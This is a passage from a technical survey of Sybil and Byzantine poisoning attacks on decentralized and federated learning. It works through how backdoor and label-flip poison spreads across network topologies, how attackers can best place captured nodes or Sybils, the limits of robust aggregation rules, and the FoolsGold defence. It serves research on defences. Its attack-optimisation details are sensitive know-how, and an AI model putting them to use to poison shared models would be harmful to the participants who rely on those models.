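On a ring of five nodes, each node averages three models with weights of 1/3. In the first round, the attacker's two neighbours each get an exposure of 1/3, and the two more distant nodes get none. The mean over the four honest nodes is

$$\frac{1/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 0}{4} = \frac{1}{6}$$

By then, the attacker also has an exposure of 1/3, because it gives its own poisoned model the same weight as its neighbours do. In the second round, it adds another dose and sends a deviation of 4/3. A neighbour averages this with its own 1/3 and the 0 from its other side, and gets 5/9. A distant node averages 1/3, 0 and 0, and gets 1/9. The mean exposure is now 1/3.

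In a complete network of five nodes, all the weights are 1/5. Every node's exposure is 1/5 after one round and 2/5 after two.

| Rounds | Ring: attacker's neighbours | Ring: distant nodes | Ring: mean | Complete network: every honest node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 7/9 | 7/27 | 14/27 | 3/5 |

The complete network has the higher mean exposure, but the attacker's neighbours on the ring have the highest individual exposure, so the mean alone doesn't show which network is safer. Suppose a backdoor starts to work at an exposure of 1/2. After two rounds, it would work at two nodes on the ring and none in the complete network. After three, it would still work at only two nodes on the ring, but at all four honest nodes in the complete network.

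The difference between the two means soon levels off near 1/10, which is half of what one round adds in the complete network. After 30 rounds, the scores are about 5.9 and 6. In a network this small, the topology affects how soon the poison arrives but hardly changes the total. But on a ring of 60 nodes, the poison needs 30 rounds just to reach the opposite side.

### Which positions keep their influence

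The two scores converge because the weights are symmetric in both networks. Under symmetric weights, every node's share of every other node's model approaches 1/*n* as the averaging continues, so a good position is only a head start. If nodes give equal shares in a network where degrees differ, a well-connected node has a permanent advantage. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026), in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, show that the long-run influence of node *i* is

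$$\frac{d_i + 1}{2E + N}$$

where *N* is the number of nodes and *E* the number of links. The reason is that a node with $d_i$ neighbours appears in $d_i + 1$ averages, counting its own. If each model counts $d_i + 1$ times, an averaging step leaves the total unchanged, and $2E + N$ is the sum of these counts.

In a star network where one hub links to four other nodes, the hub's long-run influence is 5/13 and each outer node's is 2/13. With symmetric weights, each node's would be 1/5. The same formula applies to honest data, so if the only node with correctly labelled 1s has one link and a label-flipping Sybil has nine, the Sybil's training carries five times as much weight. In a dense random network, most nodes have close to the average number of links, and Palmieri and colleagues find that influence is then nearly uniform.

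According to this formula, links between Sybils help the attacker. Suppose five honest nodes form a ring, and two Sybils have one attack edge each. The Sybils' combined influence is 4/21, or 19%. A link between them raises it to 6/23, or 26%, because each Sybil's average then gives less weight to honest models. This seems to contradict Gaucher and colleagues because Palmieri and colleagues assume that every node, including the Sybils, averages as the protocol requires. If the Sybils ignore the models they receive, honest nodes don't influence them, and the link adds nothing.

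### Why weak poison may fade with distance

Byzantine Placement Influence treats all poison as permanent. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, borrow from models of epidemics and add recovery. If $s_i^t$ is the strength of the backdoor at node *i*, their model is

$$s_i^{t+1} = (1 - \lambda_i) \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j^t + u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the dose that node *i* adds if it is malicious, and $\lambda_i$ is the fraction of the backdoor that an honest node's training removes each round. Malicious nodes have $\lambda_i = 0$. Pan and Tang acknowledge that a fixed rate only roughly approximates what happens in a neural network.

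The effect of distance is easiest to work out on a very long ring. Suppose the attacker keeps its own backdoor at full strength and every honest node has the same λ. Once the levels have settled, each honest node satisfies

$$s_i = (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{s_{i-1} + s_i + s_{i+1}}{3}$$

The solution is a level that shrinks by a constant factor *r* with each link, where $r + 1/r = 3/(1-\lambda) - 1$.

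| Removed per round (λ) | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 71% | 59% | 42% |
| 10% | 57% | 32% | 18% | 6% |
| 30% | 34% | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |

Averaging alone (λ = 0) only delays the poison. If nodes also remove even a little of it, distant nodes are safer because the poison arrives later and more nodes weaken it along the way. When λ is 30%, an attacker has to make the backdoor almost three times as strong to reach one link further, whereas when λ is 1%, doubling its strength extends its reach by four links. A weak backdoor may therefore work only near its source. Gabrielli and Tolomei saw this on a ring, where a backdoor survived for only some hops.

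Pan and Tang also state a general bound, under which the poison falls by at least a factor of 1 − λ per link. The proof has a gap because it applies the honest nodes' removal rate to the attacker's node, whose rate the model sets to zero. If the attacker's node keeps most of its own model in each average, as Pan and Tang's attackers do, poison builds up there and the amount reaching its neighbours can exceed the bound.

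To test the model, Pan and Tang ranked the nodes of 20-node networks by predicted poison, with λ = 0.3, and compared this with the ranking by measured attack success. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.49 for a text classifier and 0.68 for a traffic-sign classifier. Ignoring ties, the model put about 75% and 84% of node pairs in the right order, respectively. The ranking is therefore informative, but it gives little indication of how high the success rate will be at any particular node.

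The removal rate is unlikely to be a single number. *DICE* traces a node's influence along each path through the network as a product of mixing weights and of terms that describe local training. The training terms come from a short calculation. If an honest node's parameters are off by a small amount δ, its gradient changes by about *H*δ, where the matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. One gradient step with learning rate η then turns the drift into

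$$(I - \eta H)\,\delta$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged. In a direction where η times the curvature is 0.3, the step removes 30% of the drift. In a flat direction, it removes nothing, and if the loss curves downwards, the drift grows.

This fits the earlier argument that honest data counteracts label flips more directly than backdoors. A node with no examples of the flipped class may still pass the flip on. A backdoor can lie in directions where the honest loss is flat, so λ would be close to zero and distance would offer little protection. Pan and Tang argue instead that ordinary training gradually overwrites backdoors as though they were noise. The mixed results on how long backdoors last suggest that both can happen.

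*DICE* concludes that influence decays exponentially with the number of hops. This is true along a single path, because every mixing weight on it is less than one, but the number of paths can also grow exponentially with their length. Without training to remove the drift, these two effects cancel, so the first row of the table stays at 100%.

### When attackers get in each other's way

An attacker who can capture two nodes might choose the two with the most links. In many networks, however, well-connected nodes are close together, so they reach many of the same nodes and partly poison each other. Suppose the attacker captures two nodes on a ring of six:

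| Position of the two attackers | Honest nodes reached in round 1 | Exposure after 1 round | Exposure after 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 2 | 1/6 | 7/18 |
| One honest node between them | 3 | 1/3 | 11/18 |
| Opposite each other | 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Two adjacent attackers each waste one of their two links on the other. With symmetric weights, differences in Byzantine Placement Influence come entirely from this kind of waste. Over *T* rounds, every malicious node spreads a total exposure of exactly *T*, wherever it is. Any exposure that doesn't reach honest nodes goes to malicious ones, including the sender. For a given number of attackers, the best placement is therefore the one that sends the least exposure back to malicious nodes.

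The score doesn't fall when two attackers reach the same honest node. In the second row of the table, the middle node gets a double dose in the first round, and the mean is the same as when four nodes get one dose each. In practice, the second dose may add less harm, because a model that already misclassifies every triggered image can't get any worse. But if a single dose is too small for the backdoor to work, two attackers who share a target may succeed where two with separate targets would both fail.

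In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) place attackers to limit the overlap between the regions around them. For *m* attackers in a network of *n* nodes, each node's region consists of itself and its closest nodes, about *n*/*m* in total. They choose the first attacker at random, then repeatedly add the node whose region shares the fewest nodes with the regions already covered. This spreads the attackers out but ignores the mixing weights, so a region counts the same whether the attacker has a large or small share of the averages in it.

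Piaseczny and colleagues also give a mathematical argument against choosing the nodes with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for nodes whose neighbours have high scores themselves. They derive a guaranteed minimum for the damage and show that choosing these nodes doesn't generally maximise that minimum. This is weak support, since a placement can do the most damage without having the highest guaranteed minimum. They also assume an undirected network in which every node has the same degree, and in a connected network of this kind, all nodes have the same eigenvector centrality. The case against relying on centrality therefore rests on the overlap argument and on experiments.

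### Adding Sybils compared with capturing nodes

Capturing existing nodes leaves *W* unchanged, whichever nodes the attacker picks. Adding a Sybil creates new links, which change its neighbours' degrees and therefore the mixing weights. Applying Byzantine Placement Influence to Sybils requires building the enlarged graph and recalculating *W* for every arrangement. Even a Sybil that sends a good model changes the outcome a little, because its neighbours then give less weight to other models.

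For a single node with *d* neighbours and equal shares, the two kinds of attack are easy to compare. If the attacker captures *c* of the neighbours, the malicious share is *c*/(*d* + 1). To get the same share by adding Sybils and leaving the honest neighbours in place, the attacker needs

$$s = \frac{c\,(d+1)}{d + 1 - c}$$

If a node has four neighbours, capturing one of them has the same effect as adding 1.25 Sybils, and capturing two has the same effect as adding 3.3. Capturing all four has the same effect as adding 20, because no honest neighbours remain to dilute the poison.

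The averaging rule also determines whether an attacker benefits from more identities or only from more links. The next table gives the mean exposure after one round when the attacker starts from a ring of five honest nodes.

| Attack | Attack edges | Equal shares | Symmetric weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture one node | 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Add one Sybil with two links | 2 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Add one Sybil with five links | 5 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
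| Add five Sybils with one link each | 5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Sybil has less influence than the captured node with the same two attack edges, because each of the Sybil's neighbours averages four models instead of three, and the network has five honest nodes instead of four.

With equal shares, five links do the same damage in the first round whether they belong to one Sybil or to five. Symmetric weights penalise the single Sybil, because the weight of a link depends on the higher of its two nodes' degrees. The total weight that other nodes give a Sybil then stays below one, however many links it has, so an attacker who wants more weight than that has to create more identities. However, the rule requires nodes to know their neighbours' degrees, and if they rely on what their neighbours report, a Sybil can gain weight by claiming to have fewer links.

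Capturing a node also removes its data from the honest side. If that node held the only correctly labelled 1s, the attacker gains a malicious node and removes the data that would most counteract its label flip. Adding Sybils leaves all the honest data in place, but given the difference in cost that Mozaffari and colleagues describe, the attacker may be able to add many more Sybils than it could capture nodes.

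Sybils may also avoid the effect of distance. A captured node has only the links it had before, and its poison must pass through honest nodes to reach the rest of the network. If new nodes can choose their neighbours, the attacker can place a Sybil next to every honest node, which requires an attack edge density of at least one. The poison then reaches every honest node directly in the first round.

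## Theory: how many malicious neighbours robust averaging can bear

Under plain averaging, a node accepts any model its neighbours send. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that discards suspicious models or limits their influence. Researchers have proved how many malicious neighbours some of these rules can withstand, but an attacker who can create identities freely can exceed the limit that the proofs assume.

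### Why an average fails against one attacker

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no fixed weighted average tolerates even one Byzantine participant. Suppose a node receives models $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and gives them weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. If the last sender is malicious and wants the result to be *U*, it sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{j<n} \lambda_j V_j\Big)$$

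The honest contributions cancel out, and the average is exactly *U*. Suppose four honest models have the values 9, 10, 10 and 11 for some parameter, and each of the five models, including the attacker's, has weight 1/5. An attacker who wants *U* = 100 sends 500 − 40 = 460. The attacker must know the other models to hit *U* exactly, but any enormous number will ruin the average.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

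Suppose a node's own model has the value 10 for one parameter. Its four honest neighbours send 6, 8, 11 and 15, so the honest mean is 10. Two Sybils each send 50, which raises the plain average to 21.4.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the values and takes the middle one. For the values 6, 8, 10, 11, 15, 50 and 50, the median is 11, and it would still be 11 if the Sybils sent a million instead of 50. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping two values at each end leaves 10, 11 and 15, whose mean is 12.

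Both rules work only if the malicious share is below one half. For the trimmed mean, β must also be at least as large as that share, so someone has to estimate the share in advance, which the median doesn't require. Because both rules work parameter by parameter, they can produce a model that nobody sent. For example, the median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0).

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule that compares whole models. Two colluding attackers can defeat the obvious candidate, which keeps the model with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. In the example, if one Sybil sends 130 and the other 30, the average of all seven values is exactly 30. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the rule selects the second Sybil's model.

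Their solution, Krum, ignores distant models when it scores each candidate:

1. The node decides how many malicious models, *f*, it wants to tolerate among the *n* models it has. Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$.
2. For each model, it adds up the squared distances to the $n - f - 2$ closest other models. This is the model's score.
3. It keeps the model with the lowest score and discards the rest.

With seven models and *f* = 2, a model's score is the sum of its squared distances to the three closest models. If the Sybils send 50, the model at 8 has the lowest score, 2² + 2² + 3² = 17, and each Sybil scores 2,746. Multi-Krum averages the *m* models with the lowest scores. With *m* = 5, the result is the honest models' mean, 10.

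A less conspicuous attack changes the picture. In the last column, both Sybils send 13, which lies within the range of the honest values.

| Rule | Result if the Sybils send 50 | Result if the Sybils send 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 21.4 | 10.9 |
| Median | 11 | 11 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 12 | 11.3 |
| Krum, *f* = 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Multi-Krum, *f* = 2 and *m* = 5 | 10 | 11 |

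Krum now selects a Sybil's model, which is further from the honest mean than the plain average is. The distance between the two Sybils' models is zero, which gives each of them a low score. Sybils that all send the same model, as Werthenbach and Pouwelse's nearly do, get this advantage automatically.

A robust rule therefore may select a malicious model. Its guarantee only limits how far the result can be from the honest mean. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this with a robustness coefficient κ\*. It is the largest possible value of

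$$\frac{\text{squared distance from the result to the honest mean}}{\text{variance of the honest models}}$$

over all inputs with at most *f* malicious models. The honest variance in the example is 9.2, so Krum's error of 3 in the last column gives a ratio of 9/9.2, or about 0.98. They prove that κ\* can be finite only if $n > 2f$, and that every rule has

$$\kappa^* \ge \frac{f}{n - 2f}$$

With seven models, the minimum rises from 2/3 when two are malicious to 3 when three are, so protection weakens quickly as the malicious share approaches one half.

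Bareilles and colleagues also give the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although many practitioners already preferred it to Krum. They include one more neighbour in each Krum score than Blanchard and colleagues do. In the example, their version would select 10 instead of 8 when the Sybils send 50, but still select 13 in the other case. For 100 models, five of them malicious, their formulas put κ\* between 1.07 and 6.2 for Krum and between 0.22 and 1.9 for Multi-Krum with *m* = 95. Krum does poorly even against few attackers because it keeps a single model, including all of its noise.

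These guarantees are weaker for non-IID data because they divide by the variance of the honest models. If honest models are far apart, an attacker can move the result a long way without exceeding the bound. The bound, like model drift, concerns distance between parameters, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### Clipping towards the node's own model

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, proposed a rule designed for peer-to-peer networks. It keeps every neighbour's model but limits how far each can pull. If $\theta_i$ is the node's model after local training and $\theta_j$ a neighbour's, the node computes

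$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} w_{ij}\, \text{clip}(\theta_j - \theta_i;\, \tau_i), \qquad \text{clip}(z; \tau) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z \rVert}\right) z$$

Clipping leaves a difference alone if its length is at most τ and otherwise shortens it to τ.

In the same example, with τ = 3 and all weights equal to 1/7, the honest differences from 10 are −4, −2, +1 and +5, which are clipped to −3, −2, +1 and +3. Each Sybil contributes +3, whether it sends 13 or 50. The total is 5, so the node moves to 10 + 5/7, or about 10.7, under either attack. Each Sybil can move the node by at most 3/7, but ten Sybils could still move it much further than two.

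Choosing τ is difficult. If it is too large, the rule becomes plain averaging, and if it is zero, the node learns nothing from its neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues objected in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that the threshold in He and colleagues' proof depends only on the distances to honest neighbours, so a node would have to know who is honest to calculate it. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a practical substitute based on the closest neighbours, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

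Clipping has an advantage over rules that discard outliers. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a single link joined two tightly connected groups of nodes, and each group had images of a different five of the ten digits. Even with no attacker, the trimmed mean reached only 50% accuracy because it discarded the one model that carried information about the other five digits.

### The malicious share of each neighbourhood

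All these rules use only the models that reach one node. He et al. conclude that the weight of malicious links at each honest node matters, while the malicious share of the whole network is irrelevant.

Suppose a network has 99 honest nodes and a limit of eight neighbours per node. An attacker adds five Sybils and links them all to an honest node that has three honest neighbours. The Sybils make up less than 5% of the network but supply five of the nine models that this node combines, so they control its median. Without the neighbour limit, an attacker could instead connect a thousand Sybils to one honest node. The Sybils would be a large majority of the network, but every other honest node would have only honest neighbours, so poison could reach them only through the surrounded node.

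An honest majority in every neighbourhood isn't enough either. He and colleagues consider two large groups of honest nodes, A and B, joined by a single link. One malicious node has one link to each group. Every node in A holds the number 0, and the nodes want to agree on the average. In one scenario, B also holds 0, while the malicious node imitates a whole group that holds 1. In the other, B holds 1, while the malicious node imitates a group that holds 0. The correct average is 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, but the nodes in A can't tell the two apart. Whatever value they choose, it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the scenarios. The attack works because the honest groups are so weakly connected to each other.

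### Algebraic connectivity

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, turned this dependence on honest links into a precise limit. They call an exchange between nodes *r*-robust if it brings the honest nodes closer, on average, to the mean $\bar\theta$ of their starting models, whatever those models are and whatever the attacker sends:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \theta_i^{\text{new}} - \bar\theta \rVert^2 \;\le\; r \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \theta_i - \bar\theta \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with } r < 1$$

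*H* is the set of honest nodes. A rule that fails this test may leave the honest nodes no better off than if they had ignored each other.

Their limit depends on the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which comes from a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal contains each node's number of honest neighbours, and there is a −1 wherever two honest nodes have a link. For a ring of four honest nodes, the Laplacian is

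$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvalue of *L* is a number μ for which some non-zero vector *v* satisfies $Lv = \mu v$. The smallest is always 0, for the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), where all nodes agree. Multiplying *L* by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so 2 is also an eigenvalue. The four eigenvalues are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The second smallest, written $\mu_2$, is called the algebraic connectivity, and here it is 2. It measures how fast gossip averaging removes the slowest-fading disagreement among the honest nodes, and it is zero if the honest part of the network is disconnected.

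Let *b* be the largest number of malicious neighbours of any honest node, with every link given weight one. (For other weights, *b* is the largest total malicious weight, and $\mu_2$ changes in proportion.) Gaucher and colleagues prove two results:

- If $4b < \mu_2$, one exchange with their practical clipping rule, CS₊, is *r*-robust.
- If $2b \ge \mu_2$, no algorithm can be *r*-robust on every network with these values of *b* and $\mu_2$.

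CS₊ sets the threshold to the length of the 2*b*-th largest difference. In the example with two Sybils at 50, the differences have lengths 40, 40, 5, 4, 2 and 1, so with *b* = 2 the threshold is the fourth largest length, 4. With weights of 1/7, the node moves to 11. The node needs a value for *b* but doesn't need to know which neighbours are honest.

| Honest part of the network | $\mu_2$ | Largest *b* below the general limit | Largest *b* covered by CS₊ |
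|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of 60 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete, 10 nodes | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Complete, 60 nodes | 60 | 29 | 14 |
| Two complete groups of 13, with 8 links from each node to the other group | 16 | 7 | 3 |

In a complete network, $\mu_2$ equals the number of honest nodes, so the general limit requires more than two honest nodes for every malicious one, or a malicious share below one third. This limit was already known from distributed computing. CS₊ has a guarantee for malicious shares up to one fifth. With a central server, the limit is one half. Peer-to-peer networks tolerate less because a malicious node can send different messages to different neighbours.

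The proof of the general limit uses this ability. It considers three equally large groups, each fully connected inside, with *k* links from every node to each of the other groups. One group is malicious, but the honest nodes don't know which. Suppose everyone in group 1 holds *x*, group 2 reports *x* and group 3 reports *y*. If group 3 is malicious, all honest nodes already agree, and an *r*-robust algorithm must leave them at *x*. Group 1 must therefore stay at *x* whenever it receives these reports. Now suppose group 2 is honest but holds *y*, and the malicious group 3 reports *x* to group 1 and *y* to group 2. By the same reasoning, both honest groups keep their values, so they never get closer.

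Each honest node in this construction has *k* malicious neighbours, and $\mu_2$ is exactly 2*k* regardless of group size. Adding honest nodes within a group gives nodes more honest neighbours without raising the limit.

An attack may fail even when it exceeds the limit. Gaucher and colleagues stress that a particular network may tolerate more than *b* = $\mu_2$/2, and that researchers might prove this using some other property of the network. They also leave open whether a practical rule can close the gap between the two results.

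Even below the limit, the guarantee covers only a single exchange. In a complete network of 60 honest nodes with six malicious neighbours each, one exchange with CS₊ reduces the mean squared distance from the honest starting mean by at least 60%. After many exchanges, the honest nodes agree with each other, but the attacker may have shifted the value they agree on. In this example, the proven bound on the squared shift is larger than the honest models' initial variance.

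To test robust rules, Gaucher and colleagues built an attack called Spectral Heterogeneity. It uses the eigenvector *v* of $\mu_2$, whose positive and negative entries typically divide the network into two weakly connected parts. The malicious nodes push the honest nodes in the two parts in opposite directions to split the network. An earlier attack by He and colleagues, Dissensus, pushes each node away from its honest neighbours and aims only at the next exchange, whereas Spectral Heterogeneity targets the disagreement that takes longest to disappear. To use it, the attacker needs to know the honest nodes' models and the links between those nodes.

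### Fixed bounds and free identities

The conditions above compare *b*, which an attacker can raise, with $\mu_2$, which depends only on links between honest nodes. In the complete network of 60 honest nodes, 15 Sybils linked to every node are enough to void the guarantee for CS₊, and 30 reach the general limit. On a ring, one Sybil next to any honest node is enough.

The simpler rules have the same weakness. In the example with five honest values, the trimmed mean drops two values at each end, so a third Sybil that sends 50 raises the result from 12 to 21.5. Five Sybils raise the median to 32.5. The node could plan for more attackers, but then it would discard more honest models, and no setting helps once the Sybils are in the majority. He and colleagues call Sybil attacks "an important orthogonal issue", which means their theorem takes the set of participants as given.

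One defence is to cap each node's degree, which also limits its number of Sybil neighbours. Gaucher and colleagues note that under symmetric weights, a malicious neighbour's share of the weight is at most $1/(d_i + 1)$ at a node with $d_i$ neighbours, even if it lies about its own degree. But the cap also limits honest links. Unless the honest part of the network is complete, its algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ can't exceed the smallest number of honest neighbours that any honest node has. With a cap of eight, an honest node with two Sybil neighbours has at most six honest ones, so $\mu_2$ is at most 6, while CS₊ needs more than 8. Three Sybils at one node exceed even the general limit. A cap therefore restores the guarantee only if nodes reserve most of their links for neighbours they have reason to trust, and if the links among those neighbours make $\mu_2$ large enough.

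Another defence is to stop attackers from choosing their links. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each honest node requests models from *s* randomly chosen participants every round, and a Sybil can't send its model to a node that hasn't requested it. The number of malicious models a node receives still varies by chance, so El Mrini and colleagues look for an upper bound $\hat b$ that, with high probability, holds for every honest node in every round. They call $\hat b/(s+1)$ the effective adversarial fraction.

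The effective fraction of malicious models can be much higher than the malicious share of the network. Take 100 nodes, ten of them malicious, and let each honest node request 15 models per round. Each request returns 1.5 malicious models on average. Over 200 rounds, however, the 90 honest nodes make 18,000 random draws, and some will contain many more. There is at least a 97% chance that no draw contains more than seven malicious models, which gives an effective fraction of 7/16, or 44%. Larger samples bring it closer to 10%. For a fixed malicious share, the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

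El Mrini and colleagues assume that fewer than half of all nodes are malicious, but their convergence proof needs much more than that. It asks for

$$\kappa + \frac{1}{\hat h} < \frac{1}{6}$$

where κ bounds the aggregation rule's error in the same way as κ\* and $\hat h$ is the guaranteed number of honest models in each average. Bareilles and colleagues' minimum for κ\* then implies an effective fraction below one eighth, so the proof doesn't cover the example with 44%.

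If nodes request models from randomly chosen peers, the attacker can't choose its links, but it can still create any number of identities. If it runs as many Sybils as there are honest nodes, about half of all requested models will be malicious. The nodes also need a list of participants to draw from, which a permissionless network doesn't provide.

If each identity costs the attacker *c*, a budget of *M* limits the attacker to at most *M*/*c* identities. Under random requests, an attacker who wants to control a tenth of the nodes in a network with *H* honest ones needs *H*/9 identities, so the cost of the attack rises with the size of the network. If Sybils can choose their neighbours, the cost of attacking one node does not depend on the network's size, because a few identities around that node are enough.

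## Experiments with a central server: what a few Sybils can do and whether similarity gives them away

Research on Sybil poisoning began with federated learning, where one server averages every update and sends everyone the same model. Network topology plays no part there, so an experiment can isolate the effect of each extra identity. The server also has access to every participant's updates. In a 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues measured the attack in this setting and then built FoolsGold, a defence that identifies Sybils by how similar their updates are.

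### Two Sybils against ten honest clients

Fung and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier for 3,000 rounds. Ten honest clients each held the images of a single digit, and each Sybil held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

| | No Sybils | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s that the model reads as 7s | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| 1s that the model reads correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
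| Accuracy on the other nine digits | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

The jump between one Sybil and two comes from the balance of weights on the 1s. Only one honest client held 1s, and the server gave every client the same weight. Let *h* be the total weight of clients that label 1s correctly and *s* the weight of those that label them 7. For a typical image of a 1, training then minimises

$$-h \ln p_1 - s \ln p_7$$

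where $p_1$ and $p_7$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two labels. The minimum is at $p_1 = h/(h+s)$ and $p_7 = s/(h+s)$. With one Sybil, both are 1/2, so small differences between images decide which label wins. The results fit this: 60.7% and 35.9% add up to 96.6%, almost exactly the share of 1s that the unpoisoned model recognised. With two Sybils, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and 7 wins nearly every time.

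The attack worked when a single client held all the 1s, and the balance would have been the same if the 1s had been split evenly. If ten clients each held all ten digits in equal numbers, 1s would make up a tenth of each client's batch, so together the ten clients would give the 1s the same weight as one client with nothing but 1s. A Sybil that trains only on mislabelled 1s puts its whole weight on that digit. The attacker does need more Sybils as the number of honest clients grows. Against 1,000 honest clients with evenly spread digits, it would need more than 100 Sybils, or about 9% of all participants.

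Fung and colleagues point out that when a server weights clients by how many examples they have, an attacker can gain weight by copying its own data, without creating another identity.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, repeated the attack with up to nine Sybils and several robust rules on the server. Multi-Krum did badly even when given the true number of Sybils. It discards the updates furthest from their neighbours, and it discarded honest clients because those with different digits send very different updates, while the Sybils' updates lie close together. The 2018 paper puts Multi-Krum's limit at about a third of participants, or five Sybils beside ten honest clients, although Krum's formal condition would allow seven. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of Sybils rose. The same happened with a backdoor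 version of the attack.

Checking each update against test images didn't help either. Fung and colleagues gave the server 10,000 images of all ten digits and let it reject any update that lowered accuracy on them. With five Sybils present, every client except the honest one with the 1s scored negative in every round. The server would have rejected nine of the ten honest clients, because an update based on a single digit makes the model worse at the others.

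A few Sybils can also prolong training. Many servers stop training when the error or the size of the updates levels off. In the 2020 experiments, five Sybils among ten honest clients kept a model from settling, so training went on for as long as the attacker wanted. Multi-Krum prevented this when it was set to tolerate more Sybils than were present, but not when it was set to tolerate only two.

### How FoolsGold weights each client

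FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers. It relies on the fact that honest clients train on different data, while Sybils in a targeted attack all push the model towards the same error. In each round, the server does the following.

1. **History.** It adds up all the updates that client *i* has sent so far: $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$. Single updates are noisy because clients train on random batches, and some of the noise cancels out in the sum.
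2. **Similarity.** It compares the directions of every two histories by their cosine similarity,

$$c_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\, \lVert H_j \rVert}$$

   which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Sending a longer or shorter update doesn't change it. Client *i*'s highest similarity to any other client is $v_i$.

3. **Pardoning.** If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This protects an honest client that somewhat resembles a Sybil, since the Sybil will usually have a closer match elsewhere.
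4. **First weight.** It sets $a_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, so a client with a near-double gets a weight near zero.
5. **Rescaling.** It divides all the weights by the largest one, so at least one client keeps full weight.
6. **Logit.** It replaces each weight with

$$\kappa\left(\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i} + 0.5\right)$$

   and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. With κ = 1, the value in the experiments, weights below about 0.38 become 0 and weights above about 0.62 become 1.

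7. **Update.** It multiplies each client's current update by its weight and adds the results to the shared model.

Suppose a model has two parameters, client A is honest, and B and C are Sybils. Each client's history has length 5. The similarity between B and C is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/25 = 0.96, while A's similarity is 0 to B and 0.28 to C.

| | A (honest) | B (Sybil) | C (Sybil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | (−3, 4) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
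| Highest similarity | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| After pardoning | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| First weight | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Final weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The logit step is useful here even though the Sybils' weights are already tiny, because an attacker can increase their total weight by adding identities. If each of 990 Sybils kept a weight of 0.044, together they would have as much weight as 43 honest clients. When Fung and colleagues ran an attack with 990 Sybils and ten honest clients, it succeeded without the logit step and failed with it.

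If C weren't in the example, A and B would have a similarity of 0 and both would get full weight. Nothing in their histories would reveal which of them was malicious.

### What FoolsGold stopped, and under which conditions

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on digits, faces, product reviews and records of network traffic, with between 10 and 50 honest clients. FoolsGold stopped most of the attacks, including those in which several groups of Sybils attacked different classes at once. Attacks by five Sybils succeeded at most 2% of the time for any pair of source and target digits. Fung and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class per client to the same mix for everyone, and the attack success rate stayed at about 1% or below. Even when honest clients had similar data, their updates differed enough to distinguish them from Sybils, because they trained on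 different random batches.

Most of these tests used a simpler version of FoolsGold than the seven steps above, comparing only the current round's updates. In a harder test, with very small batches and some correctly labelled data among the Sybils' examples, FoolsGold stopped the attack only when it used the history of updates.

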